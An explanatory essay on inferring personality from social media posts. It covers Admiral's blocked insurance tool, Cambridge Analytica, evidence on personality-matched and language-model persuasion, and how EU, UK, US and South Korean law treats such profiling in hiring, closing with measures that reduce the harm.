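Facebook blocked Admiral's insurance discount tool just before its launch on 2 November. IBTimes UK's *Facebook blocks 'shambolic and intrusive' Admiral insurance discount tool* reports that the tool broke section 3.15 of Facebook's platform policy, which barred companies from using Facebook data to decide who was eligible for a service. Facebook let Admiral use accounts only for login and identity checks.

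Admiral had said that the scheme was voluntary. It had also said that it would use the data only to give discounts, according to Borrell (2016) in *Facebook blocks plan to discount car insurance based on social media posts*. A discount still puts pressure on people to agree. On a £1,500 policy, a driver who refused would have given up the chance to save between £75 and £225. Drivers who agreed but used too many exclamation marks could also have paid more than others with the same driving record.

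The psychologist David Stillwell, who had created the myPersonality app, defended the science behind the idea. In *There really is a link between your Facebook posts and your personality*, Stillwell (2016) gives the example that a liking for whitewater rafting could be a sign of higher risk to an insurer. He was right that posts contain some information about personality. But an insurer needs to predict claims, and posts would probably be a poor guide to driving for the same reason they are a poor guide to job performance. Admiral could have tested this by comparing customers' posts with their later accidents.

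Facebook blocked the app, so no driver got a worse price from it, and the case is evidence only of what the company intended. Insurers remained interested in social media. Two years later, Which?'s *Could your Facebook posts affect your car insurance quotes?* (2018) explained to consumers how insurers use public posts.

### Cambridge Analytica: how the data was taken

Admiral's customers would at least have known about the scheme, but most of the people whose data reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, did not know this was happening. According to the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint (FTC, 2019), the firm's managers learned in late 2013 or early 2014 of University of Cambridge research that predicted Big Five traits from Facebook profiles. They then worked with Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at the university who had built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife.

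Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, later examined the company's computers and documents. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) explains that about 300,000 people worldwide used the app, which included a personality quiz. The app collected their Facebook likes, as well as data about their Facebook friends unless those friends had changed their privacy settings to prevent it. Facebook estimated that the app collected data on as many as 87 million people, about 290 for every person who had used it.

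Kogan built a model from the quiz answers and likes of the app's users, then applied it to their friends. The friends had answered no questions themselves but were profiled because someone they knew had taken a quiz.

The app's users did not know the full terms either. According to JD Supra's *FTC Issues Opinion and Final Order*, the FTC alleged that the app told users it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but collected their Facebook user IDs. In December 2019, the commission ruled that Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data by deception. Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) gives the commission's estimate of 250,000 to 270,000 app users and another 50 to 65 million people, which is lower than Facebook's.

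Facebook began restricting apps' access to friends' data in April 2014. In May it rejected Kogan's request to keep that access beyond the following year, but it left the app running during a grace period. In June, Kogan's company signed a contract to sell the data, or scores derived from it, to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company. The two companies matched the data to records on about 30 million American voters, using name, date of birth and location. The resulting files could contain a voter's name, address, likely party and predicted personality.

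### Cambridge Analytica: how well the profiling worked

How the data was taken is well documented, but there is little evidence that the profiles were accurate or changed votes. The ICO found that the company mostly used standard, freely available software. Its models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but their accuracy on anyone else was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the company's claims and its work. The company's claim to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans also appeared to be exaggerated.

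The regulator gave no accuracy figure. In 2018, Kogan told colleagues his best guess was that the scores were six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than to get all five right. He had reason to play down the project by then, but weak predictions would fit the other research on digital footprints.

The ICO also could not establish which parts of Kogan's data, if any, a particular campaign had used. It suspected that some of the data or scores had informed advertising in American campaigns, possibly including the 2016 presidential election. The data sold to the company covered American voters, so it could not have been used in the Brexit referendum. The ICO found that Cambridge Analytica took no part in the referendum beyond early enquiries involving the party UKIP, but *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, a study of personalised political adverts,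 repeats the claim that the company worked for the Vote Leave campaign.

Poor predictions would not excuse how the company got the data. Millions of people lost control of information they had shared with friends, whether or not anyone profiled them correctly or changed their vote.

### Whether matching a message to personality works

Cambridge Analytica sold its services on the premise that people are easier to persuade with messages matched to their personality. The best-known support comes from a 2017 advertising experiment on Facebook by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski and colleagues, which reached more than 3.5 million people. Adverts matched to people's extraversion or openness got up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* cites the experiment as a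 sign of how third parties could exploit knowledge of personality.

Those percentages are relative to very small numbers. In the part of the experiment that advertised beauty products, about 3.1 million people saw the adverts and 390 bought something. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, matching accounted for only about 80 extra purchases. In 2018, Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook's software, rather than chance, determined who saw each advert. Some of the difference may therefore have come from who saw the adverts and not from the match.

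Language models remove one of the main obstacles to personalised persuasion, which is having to write a separate message for each kind of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT wrote messages to suit people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* likewise found that political adverts matched to personality worked better than unmatched ones. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that such adverts kept an advantage even when a pop-up alerted people to the targeting.

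Those studies mostly measured personality with questionnaires. A 2022 experiment by Brahim Zarouali and colleagues came closer to profiling from posts, because an algorithm estimated participants' extraversion from their own writing. Political adverts that matched the estimate were more persuasive than those that did not.

Other experiments found little or no benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 8,587 people. The messages changed opinions, but tailored ones worked no better than generic ones. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found no clear advantage for customised messages. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations with 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Personalisation added less than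 one percentage point to the change in opinions, much less than training or instructing a model to be persuasive did.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hackenburg and Margetts tailored their messages to demographic details such as age and gender, not to personality. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with their critics that the result does not rule out an effect, and say it may be a lower limit on what such models can do. The political messages were also about issues on which many people already had opinions, while a shopper may have no strong view about a face cream.

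A 2025 debate experiment with 900 participants, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, reported a much larger figure. When GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details, the odds of greater agreement were 81 percent higher than with a human debater, roughly the difference between a 50 percent chance and a 64 percent chance. But the details were again demographic and political, and the 81 percent figure compares GPT-4 with humans rather than with the same model without those details.

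People's reactions to a message can also be a poor guide to what they do next. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments on charitable giving in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality. The changes affected participants' trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Errors in the inferred personality reduce any real benefit further. Suppose a matched advert persuades 12 percent of people and a mismatched one 10 percent. Assigning the two adverts at random would persuade 11 percent, and perfect knowledge of everyone's personality would raise that to 12. A program whose scores correlate with the trait at 0.3 puts about 60 percent of people on the right side of the median, so it would persuade 11.2 percent, a fifth of the possible gain. In a campaign that reaches a million people, it would persuade about 2,000 more people than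 random assignment would. The campaign would have to profile all million people to do this, and it would misjudge about 400,000 of them.

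## What the law forbids and requires

None of the legal systems described here bans personality inference outright. The rules depend on who makes the inference and what decision follows from it. For example, a retailer might pay a vendor to analyse a job applicant's public posts. The vendor's report calls her an introvert, rates her high in neuroticism and gives her 2 out of 5 for fit with a store manager's job. The retailer rejects her and never mentions the report. A retailer in Dublin would probably already have broken several rules, while in Dallas the applicant's best claim may depend on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

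### Personal data in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The vendor's report clearly counts as profiling. It is also personal data, whether or not it is accurate. In Nowak (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments of a person.

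Under the GDPR, the retailer and the vendor each need one of six legal bases to process a post, even if the post is public. Consent rarely works in hiring, because an applicant who fears being rejected cannot refuse freely. Most employers would instead claim a "legitimate interest", which means showing that they need the data and that the applicant's interests do not outweigh theirs. In a 2017 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities told employers to consider whether a profile serves business or private purposes, to collect only what the job requires, and to warn applicants, for example in the job advert.

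The retailer would have the most trouble showing that it needs personality scores from posts, because a structured interview predicts job performance far better and does not intrude on anyone's private life.

The GDPR also normally requires a company that gets someone's personal data from another source to tell that person within a month and say where the data came from. The applicant can ask for a copy of the report. She can also object to the profiling, and the retailer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

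Correcting the report is harder. Guidelines from the same authorities apply the right of correction to the profile as well as to the posts behind it. The person profiled can have the report corrected if the vendor analysed someone else's account by mistake. But if she only disagrees that she is an introvert, the vendor can reply that the report accurately records its model's estimate. The court in Nowak similarly explained that an exam candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong answers. The person profiled may only be able to add a note saying that she disputes the result.

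Some data gets stronger protection, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Personality is not on the list, but a personality profile can still be covered if information of a listed kind can be inferred from it. In 2022, the Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal that person's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. By the same reasoning, a report that presents high neuroticism as a sign of depression probably contains health data, while an extraversion score alone probably does not.

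The stricter rules have an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. In 2024, the court read this exception narrowly in a case that the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta. Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event, but the court ruled that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his orientation to personalise his advertising.

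### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. The regulation's introduction gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it rests on a contract or consent, the applicant has the right to give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

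The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 largely removed an easy defence that vendors had against this rule, that they only supplied a score and the customer made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender then refused her a loan. She asked the agency to explain the score, and it declined to give details. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the score, since the agency would have made no decision and the lender did not know how the score worked.

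The ruling was about credit, but its reasoning fits hiring well. The vendor has made the decision if the retailer rejects everyone who scores below 3, but not if a manager reads the whole application and often overrules the score. Many cases fall in between, and the court did not say how heavily an employer must rely on the score before the vendor counts as making the decision.

A later case addressed what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough. The court suggested showing how different data would have changed the result. A vendor that uses a language model would struggle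 to give such an account, because the model's explanation may not describe how it reached the score.

### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The main data protection changes in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect in February 2026. A company can now let software make a significant decision on most legal bases, including legitimate interests, unless the decision relies on sensitive data. A British retailer could therefore reject the applicant automatically in more situations than an Irish one could, but it would still have to tell her about the decision and let her contest it with a human reviewer.

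The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, audited makers of recruitment software and published the results in November 2024. Some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from details such as their names. Others collected far more personal information than they needed from job networking sites and social media, and kept it indefinitely. The regulator fined nobody but made almost 300 recommendations, which the companies accepted in full or in part.

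Using the right of access can take persistence. David Carroll, an American academic, asked Cambridge Analytica for its data on him, and the company sent only part of it. The UK Information Commissioner's Office ordered SCL Elections, Cambridge Analytica's sister company, to provide the rest. SCL did not comply, and in January 2019 a court fined it £15,000.

Larger penalties followed from the same scandal, but they were for how companies handled data rather than for the personality profiling. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the maximum under the law at the time. The FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for a wider set of privacy failures. The FTC also ordered Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, to delete the data and anything derived from it.

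### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a separate law that regulates AI systems rather than personal data. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes recruitment, specifically software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the strict rules if it does only a minor task, such as sorting files into folders. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so a vendor of personality reports cannot use it.

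Under the high-risk rules, the vendor will have to manage risks, check its training data for bias, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The retailer will have to assign trained staff to that oversight and tell the applicant that it is using the system. She will be able to ask what part the system played in her rejection. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

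None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for recruitment and similar uses to 2 December 2027 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline last updated October 2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they only give Brussels more time. The act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

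The act's bans have applied since February 2025, and two of them mention personality. One prohibits companies and governments from some kinds of social scoring, which means rating people over time by their social behaviour or by known, inferred or predicted personality characteristics. The scoring is illegal if it leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to the behaviour or occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

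Rejecting a job applicant because of a score drawn from years of posts to friends comes close to that description. But the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines leave room for lawful evaluations made for a specific purpose, and employers will say that assessing applicants qualifies. The ban would apply more clearly if the retailer bought a general "trustworthiness" score that landlords and insurers also used.

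The other ban covers using only a profile or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment that is based on objective facts linked to a crime. According to the guidelines, the ban mainly concerns the police and those acting for them, so it would probably not apply to a shop that ranks job applicants by their supposed risk of stealing.

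A third ban probably does not cover inferring personality from text. It prohibits AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission includes recruitment in "work". But the Commission applies the ban only to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm, because the act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions such data, though the ban itself does not. The Commission's guidelines give software that detects the tone of written text as an example of what the ban does not cover. Extraversion is also a lasting trait, not an emotion. A court could interpret the ban more broadly, since the guidelines do not bind it, but the applicant could not count on that.

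People who find work through apps, such as couriers, have better protection on paper. The EU's Platform Work Directive bars these platforms from using automated systems to process data about a person's "emotional or psychological state", whether or not the data are biometric. The ban applies from the start of recruitment. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive does not specify whether a stable trait such as neuroticism counts as a "state".

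### When a profile is a credit report

The United States has no general federal privacy law. For this applicant, the closest equivalent is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). It covers reports on a person's credit and also on their "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" when a consumer reporting agency supplies them for certain decisions, including hiring. A consumer reporting agency is any business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply these reports to others.

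If the vendor's report qualifies as a consumer report, the retailer must tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain one, and get her permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, the retailer must give her a copy and time to respond. It must send her another notice after the decision, as Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains. The vendor has to investigate disputes and follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". It is unclear what that standard would mean for a personality trait, since even the questionnaire used to settle a dispute can produce a different result for the same person a month later.

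As Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* points out, these duties can apply whether a recruiter or a machine-learning model makes the decision. But they apply only if the employer obtains a report from a third party, so they do not cover a manager who reads the applicant's posts himself and decides that she is an introvert.

The FTC has applied the act to companies that collect social media data. In 2011, it treated Social Intelligence, which searched applicants' posts for employers, as a consumer reporting agency. In 2012, Spokeo, which built profiles of people from social networks and other sources and marketed them to recruiters, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had violated the act.

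Courts have not always treated information from online profiles as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Tracee Sweet sued LinkedIn over a feature that showed employers an applicant's former colleagues, whom they could contact for a reference. She said the feature had kept her from getting a job. A federal judge dismissed the case, partly because LinkedIn's users had supplied the information in order to share it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss*, 2015). That reasoning applies less to a vendor that turns posts into a new judgment about the applicant.

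### The case against Eightfold

A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, a large hiring platform, may test how the act applies to AI scores. Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued in California in January 2026. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, written by Outten & Golden and Towards Justice, alleges that Eightfold gathers data about applicants from sources such as social media profiles and rates their likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Kistler, who has about 19 years' experience in product and project management, applied for two jobs at PayPal in December 2025. She got no interview, and by her account nobody showed her a report or told her that she could dispute one.

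Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that Eightfold's software labels applicants as "team player" or "introvert", which would make this case similar to the retailer's. Eightfold has denied scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

The complaint gives fairly weak evidence that personality affects the score. It alleges that the platform makes "predictions and inferences about the candidate's personality and future", but its account of how the score works, which draws on a post by an Eightfold engineer, mentions skills, job titles, past companies and similarity to successful employees. The complaint also quotes Eightfold's privacy policy, which mentions inferences about applicants' "predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence". That wording closely follows a category in California's privacy statute,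 so companies may include it as a legal precaution. But the applicants do not need to prove that Eightfold infers personality, because the act covers other personal characteristics.

They also rely on a 2024 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a company selling algorithmic scores to employers could be a consumer reporting agency. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with dozens of others. The statute has not changed, so the court can still reach the same conclusion, but without current support from a federal agency.

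By late April 2026, the case had moved to federal court, where the parties were still arguing over the complaint. In October, Mills (2026) still treated the central question as open in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that judges should leave the matter to legislators rather than stretch a decades-old law.

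For wilful violations, the federal act allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of financial loss. For 10,000 applicants, that would total $1 million to $10 million, and a court can add punitive damages. A similar California law sets a minimum of $10,000 per person.

### Personality tests and disability

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars employers from giving applicants medical examinations before offering them a job, and some personality tests count as medical examinations. Rent-A-Center required employees seeking management jobs to answer 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which clinicians use to help diagnose mental disorders. Three brothers sued, and the company argued that it used the test only to measure personality traits. In Karraker v. Rent-A-Center (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the test was a medical examination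 because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and was likely to hurt the chances of people who had one.

An MBTI type or an extraversion score probably would not count as a medical examination, because official guidance distinguishes medical examinations from tests of honesty, tastes and habits. A neuroticism score is more likely to count, and a score for "depression risk" almost certainly would. It is less clear whether using a program to read an applicant's old posts is an examination, since the applicant answers no questions, though the employer may learn the same thing.

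She could still have a claim if she lost that argument, because the same act also bars hiring criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business. Someone whose posts describe panic attacks could argue that a cutoff on neuroticism is such a criterion.

State law can provide other grounds for a legal challenge. Massachusetts bans lie detector tests in hiring and requires job applications to include a notice about the ban. Brendan Baker, an applicant, sued the pharmacy chain CVS over video interviews in which software rated qualities such as conscientiousness and integrity, arguing that this amounted to a lie detector. A federal judge let the case continue in February 2024, and the parties later settled, so no court decided whether he was right.

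### Discrimination law and Workday

Personality is not a protected characteristic in American discrimination law, so rejecting a job applicant for being an introvert is generally legal. A personality score becomes a legal problem if it works against people of a particular race, sex, age or other protected group, even if the employer did not intend this, under the doctrine of disparate impact. Federal guidelines from 1978 use the rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's.

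A biased model can push an employer across that line. In Peters and Matz's data, women rated themselves about 0.15 standard deviations more agreeable than men did, while GPT-4 put the gap at about 0.9. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, scores follow a bell curve, and the retailer interviews the half with the highest agreeableness:

| Source of the scores | Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Men's rate ÷ women's rate |
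|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 53% | 47% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 33% | 0.48 |

The retailer stays above the four-fifths threshold if it uses the questionnaire but falls far below it if it uses GPT-4. In that case, it would have to show that choosing agreeable people is job-related and necessary.

The federal government has largely stopped supporting disparate impact claims. According to Mills, a Justice Department memo of June 2026 argued that the federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the civil rights statute. In September, 14 state attorneys general responded that they would keep enforcing the doctrine. Applicants can still bring their own suits, because Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991.

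The leading private suit is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that some of the applications involved an assessment or personality test. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In 2024, the judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group.

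Her most recent major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that applicants who live outside California can proceed with claims under the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The judge also allowed one applicant's claim that hiring software can pick up signs of illness, such as a period of medical leave, and reject people for their "inferred health status". She dismissed a new race claim by another applicant, who had not asked permission to add it. These rulings concern what the applicants may try to prove, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

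The inferred-health claim matters most for personality profiling because, if it succeeds, a vendor could be liable for a score that correlates with depression even if the word "depression" never appears in the report.

### State and city rules

Several states and New York City have their own rules for hiring software. For the rejected applicant, they stood as follows in December 2026:

| Place | Status | What she gets |
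|---|---|---|
| Illinois | In force since January 2026 | Notice that the employer uses AI, and a claim if the effect is discriminatory |
| California, civil rights rules | In force since October 2025 | A discrimination claim that expressly covers automated systems |
| California, privacy rules | Start on 1 January 2027 | Notice, access to the output, and an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| Colorado | Starts on 1 January 2027 | An explanation, correction of facts and human review |
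| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Ten business days' notice and a published bias audit |

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). xAI had already challenged the 2024 act in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that the suit could delay the new law.

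Colorado's new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, so a retailer cannot avoid it just by having a manager approve the result. It covers job applicants who live in the state. The employer has 30 days after a rejection to describe the software's role in plain language, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that people cannot correct opinions, predictions or scores. The applicant could get a wrong job title fixed, but not the label "introvert" or a score of "2 out of 5".

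Employers may also face little pressure at first, because the state's attorney general plans to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this plan is not binding, and asks for at least another year.

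California's new privacy rules are easier to avoid. They apply only to software that substantially replaces human judgment, so they don't cover a retailer whose reviewer understands the score, considers it with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently. Even without such a reviewer, the retailer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if the tool only assesses ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not discriminate. It would be difficult to show that a personality score based on posts works for that purpose.

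An older part of California's privacy law may help the applicant more. It counts inferences about a person's characteristics, psychological trends and attitudes as personal information, and since 2023 it has covered job applicants. In 2022, the state's attorney general advised that people can ask a company for the inferences it holds about them, even those it drew from public information. Only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data have to comply.

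New York City's audits compare how often software selects people of different sexes and races, but do not test whether it measures anything. A vendor that assigned personality types at random would probably pass, because every group would get similar scores. Enforcement has also been weak. The city's consumer department checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. Mills reports that since January 2026 the department has started its own investigations and issued its first real fines.

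These state rules could face federal opposition. In July, a Trump administration proposal targeted state AI laws and named Colorado's, although the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### South Korea

Since March 2024, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has let people ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. They can also refuse such a decision, unless they consented to it or a contract required it. Neither right applies to a job rejection if a manager genuinely takes part in the decision.

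South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classifies hiring as a "high-impact" use of AI. Duties such as risk management and human oversight fall mainly on companies that develop or sell AI, so the vendor would bear more of them than the retailer. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Neither law would have helped a job applicant rejected by a café for being an ENTJ, because the café did not use software to decide. A separate fair-hiring law forbids employers from asking for irrelevant details such as an applicant's appearance, home region or parents' occupations. It does not list MBTI type, and it covers only workplaces with 30 or more employees.

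### Cases the rules miss

Most of these laws exempt private use by individuals. The GDPR does not apply to "purely personal or household" activity, and the AI Act has a similar exception for people who use AI in their private lives. Someone who pastes a date's messages into a chatbot and asks for a diagnosis is therefore almost certainly acting legally. The household exemption does not cover publishing the answer online. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled against Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a web page, because information that anyone online can read is no longer a household matter.

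Defamation law gives people little protection against inferred personality labels. A court may treat "introvert" as harmless and "narcissist" as an opinion, and a person normally can't sue unless the label was communicated to someone else.

A recruiter who asks a general chatbot about an applicant gets no such exemption. In the EU, the employer is responsible for that use under the GDPR, just as it would be for a purchased report. Once the high-risk rules apply, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment tool could also take on the AI Act's duties for developers, which few employers could meet. In the United States, the credit-reporting law fits this case poorly because the chatbot's maker is not in the business of selling reports on people. A typical employer would also have no vendor contract, no audit and perhaps no record except the recruiter's chat history.

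An applicant may receive little compensation for even a clear violation if she cannot show that it harmed her. Austria's postal company used an algorithm to estimate the political leanings of much of the population. One man, upset to learn that it had linked him with a party, sought €1,000. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. He had to show actual damage, though it did not have to be serious.

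American federal courts require people who sue for damages to show concrete harm. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses claim damages for the false label. The Court held that the label had not concretely harmed the other 6,332, because it had stayed in the agency's files.

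The retailer's applicant is in a better position than those 6,332 people, because the vendor did send her report to an employer. In a California state court, she might not even need to show concrete injury. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports a ruling that people suing there under the federal credit-reporting law don't have to, though the state's appeal courts are split on the question.

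She has to find out that the report exists before she can use any of these rights. In Dublin she can ask the retailer for everything it holds about her without giving a reason, and the retailer must normally answer within a month. In Dallas she can ask a consumer reporting agency for her file, but she would need to know which company to ask. Texas's privacy law, like most state privacy laws, does not cover job applicants.

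## What reduces the harm

Legal rights mainly help people who find out that someone has profiled them. Other measures can work earlier. A developer can make the software withhold weak guesses, an employer can refuse to buy the software, and a user can edit a post before publishing it. Researchers have tested editing tools in some detail, though mostly on facts such as age and home town rather than personality. The case for withholding weak guesses and refusing to buy the software rests more on arithmetic and the software's known faults.

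### What developers can change

Reporting a score with a range instead of a four-letter type takes very little effort and shows the uncertainty. It doesn't make the guess any more accurate, though, and a hurried reader may look only at the middle of the range.

Withholding a label when the program is unsure makes a bigger difference. Suppose a program's extraversion scores correlate with a questionnaire at 0.3, and it labels someone an extravert or an introvert only when the label is at least 70 percent likely to be right. If scores follow a bell curve, it would label about 10 percent of people and be right about 74 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if it labelled everyone. At a correlation of 0.58, the best result from the guided chats, it could label about 46 percent. A vendor that charges per profile has a financial reason not to sell a program that usually gives no label.

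A minimum text length is a cruder version of the same rule. It would exclude the shortest samples but is not enough on its own, since Zhu and colleagues got weak results even from full interviews.

Users can also make a model rate traits it would sometimes skip, as Koizumi and colleagues did in their résumé study. An experiment needs complete data, but a vendor that wants a full report on every applicant could do the same.

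Testing on clean data and comparing the result with the majority baseline mainly protect buyers, who can then judge whether a high accuracy figure means anything. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) present a program that infers facts such as age and sex from a person's posts and identifies the posts it relied on. Before testing it on Reddit users from PANDORA, they kept only people whose stated age or sex was consistent over time, and removed duplicate comments and comments that directly stated the fact to be inferred. Developers of personality software would likewise have to remove comments that reveal the personality label.

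Better tests of profiling can also put privacy at risk. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that researchers still have no widely accepted benchmark for profiling, partly because a good one would need many real users' activity, labelled with sensitive facts about them. Tests on invented users avoid this problem, but those users are probably easier to profile than real ones.

### What employers can demand

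An employer can check a product's stability in an afternoon by submitting the same CV as a PDF and as plain text, then comparing the scores. Rhea and colleagues' audit included this comparison. Large differences are a good reason not to buy the product, but similar scores show only that it is consistent, not that it is accurate.

Evidence that personality scores inferred from posts predict performance in a particular job is much harder to get. The scores probably correlate with job performance at about 0.07 at best. An employer would need scores and later performance ratings for about 1,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small at the usual 5 percent significance level. For a structured interview, which has a correlation of 0.42, just over 40 people would be enough.

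Few employers have 1,600 people in the same job, but a vendor could combine data from many customers. It could also score current employees who volunteer, compare the scores with their performance and keep the results from their managers, so that nobody would lose a job because of the study. A buyer should ask for such a study before using the scores on applicants.

Showing applicants their profiles would catch factual errors, but disputes about traits are harder to settle. To settle a dispute, the applicant could take a personality questionnaire, but the employer could have used one from the start. Some applicants will not dispute their profiles, because they trust the software's judgment over their own.

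A report that linked each judgment to particular posts would at least give the applicant specific evidence to answer. Khan and colleagues tested a program that cited posts in support of its conclusions. Two team members, who did not know which posts the program had cited, judged that the cited posts supported its conclusion 85 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random posts. But the conclusions concerned facts about people, and a trait such as agreeableness may not be visible in any single post.

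### How anonymising tools edit a post

People are not good at spotting what their own writing reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 Americans to judge what a language model could infer from short texts, and the participants did only a little better than chance.

Participants also tried to rewrite the texts to prevent the inference. An earlier version of the paper, *Beyond PII* (2025), describes a text that revealed the writer's education. Removing the word "MBA" prevented the inference, but one participant removed "career-wise" and kept "MBA", which did not. ChatGPT's rewrites blocked the inference in 50 percent of texts. Rescriber, a tool designed to find and replace personal details, blocked it in 24 percent with one method and 12 percent with another.

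Tools that mask only names and addresses often miss context that a language model can use to guess things about the writer, according to *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025). *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* proposes using one model's guesses to guide another model's edits.

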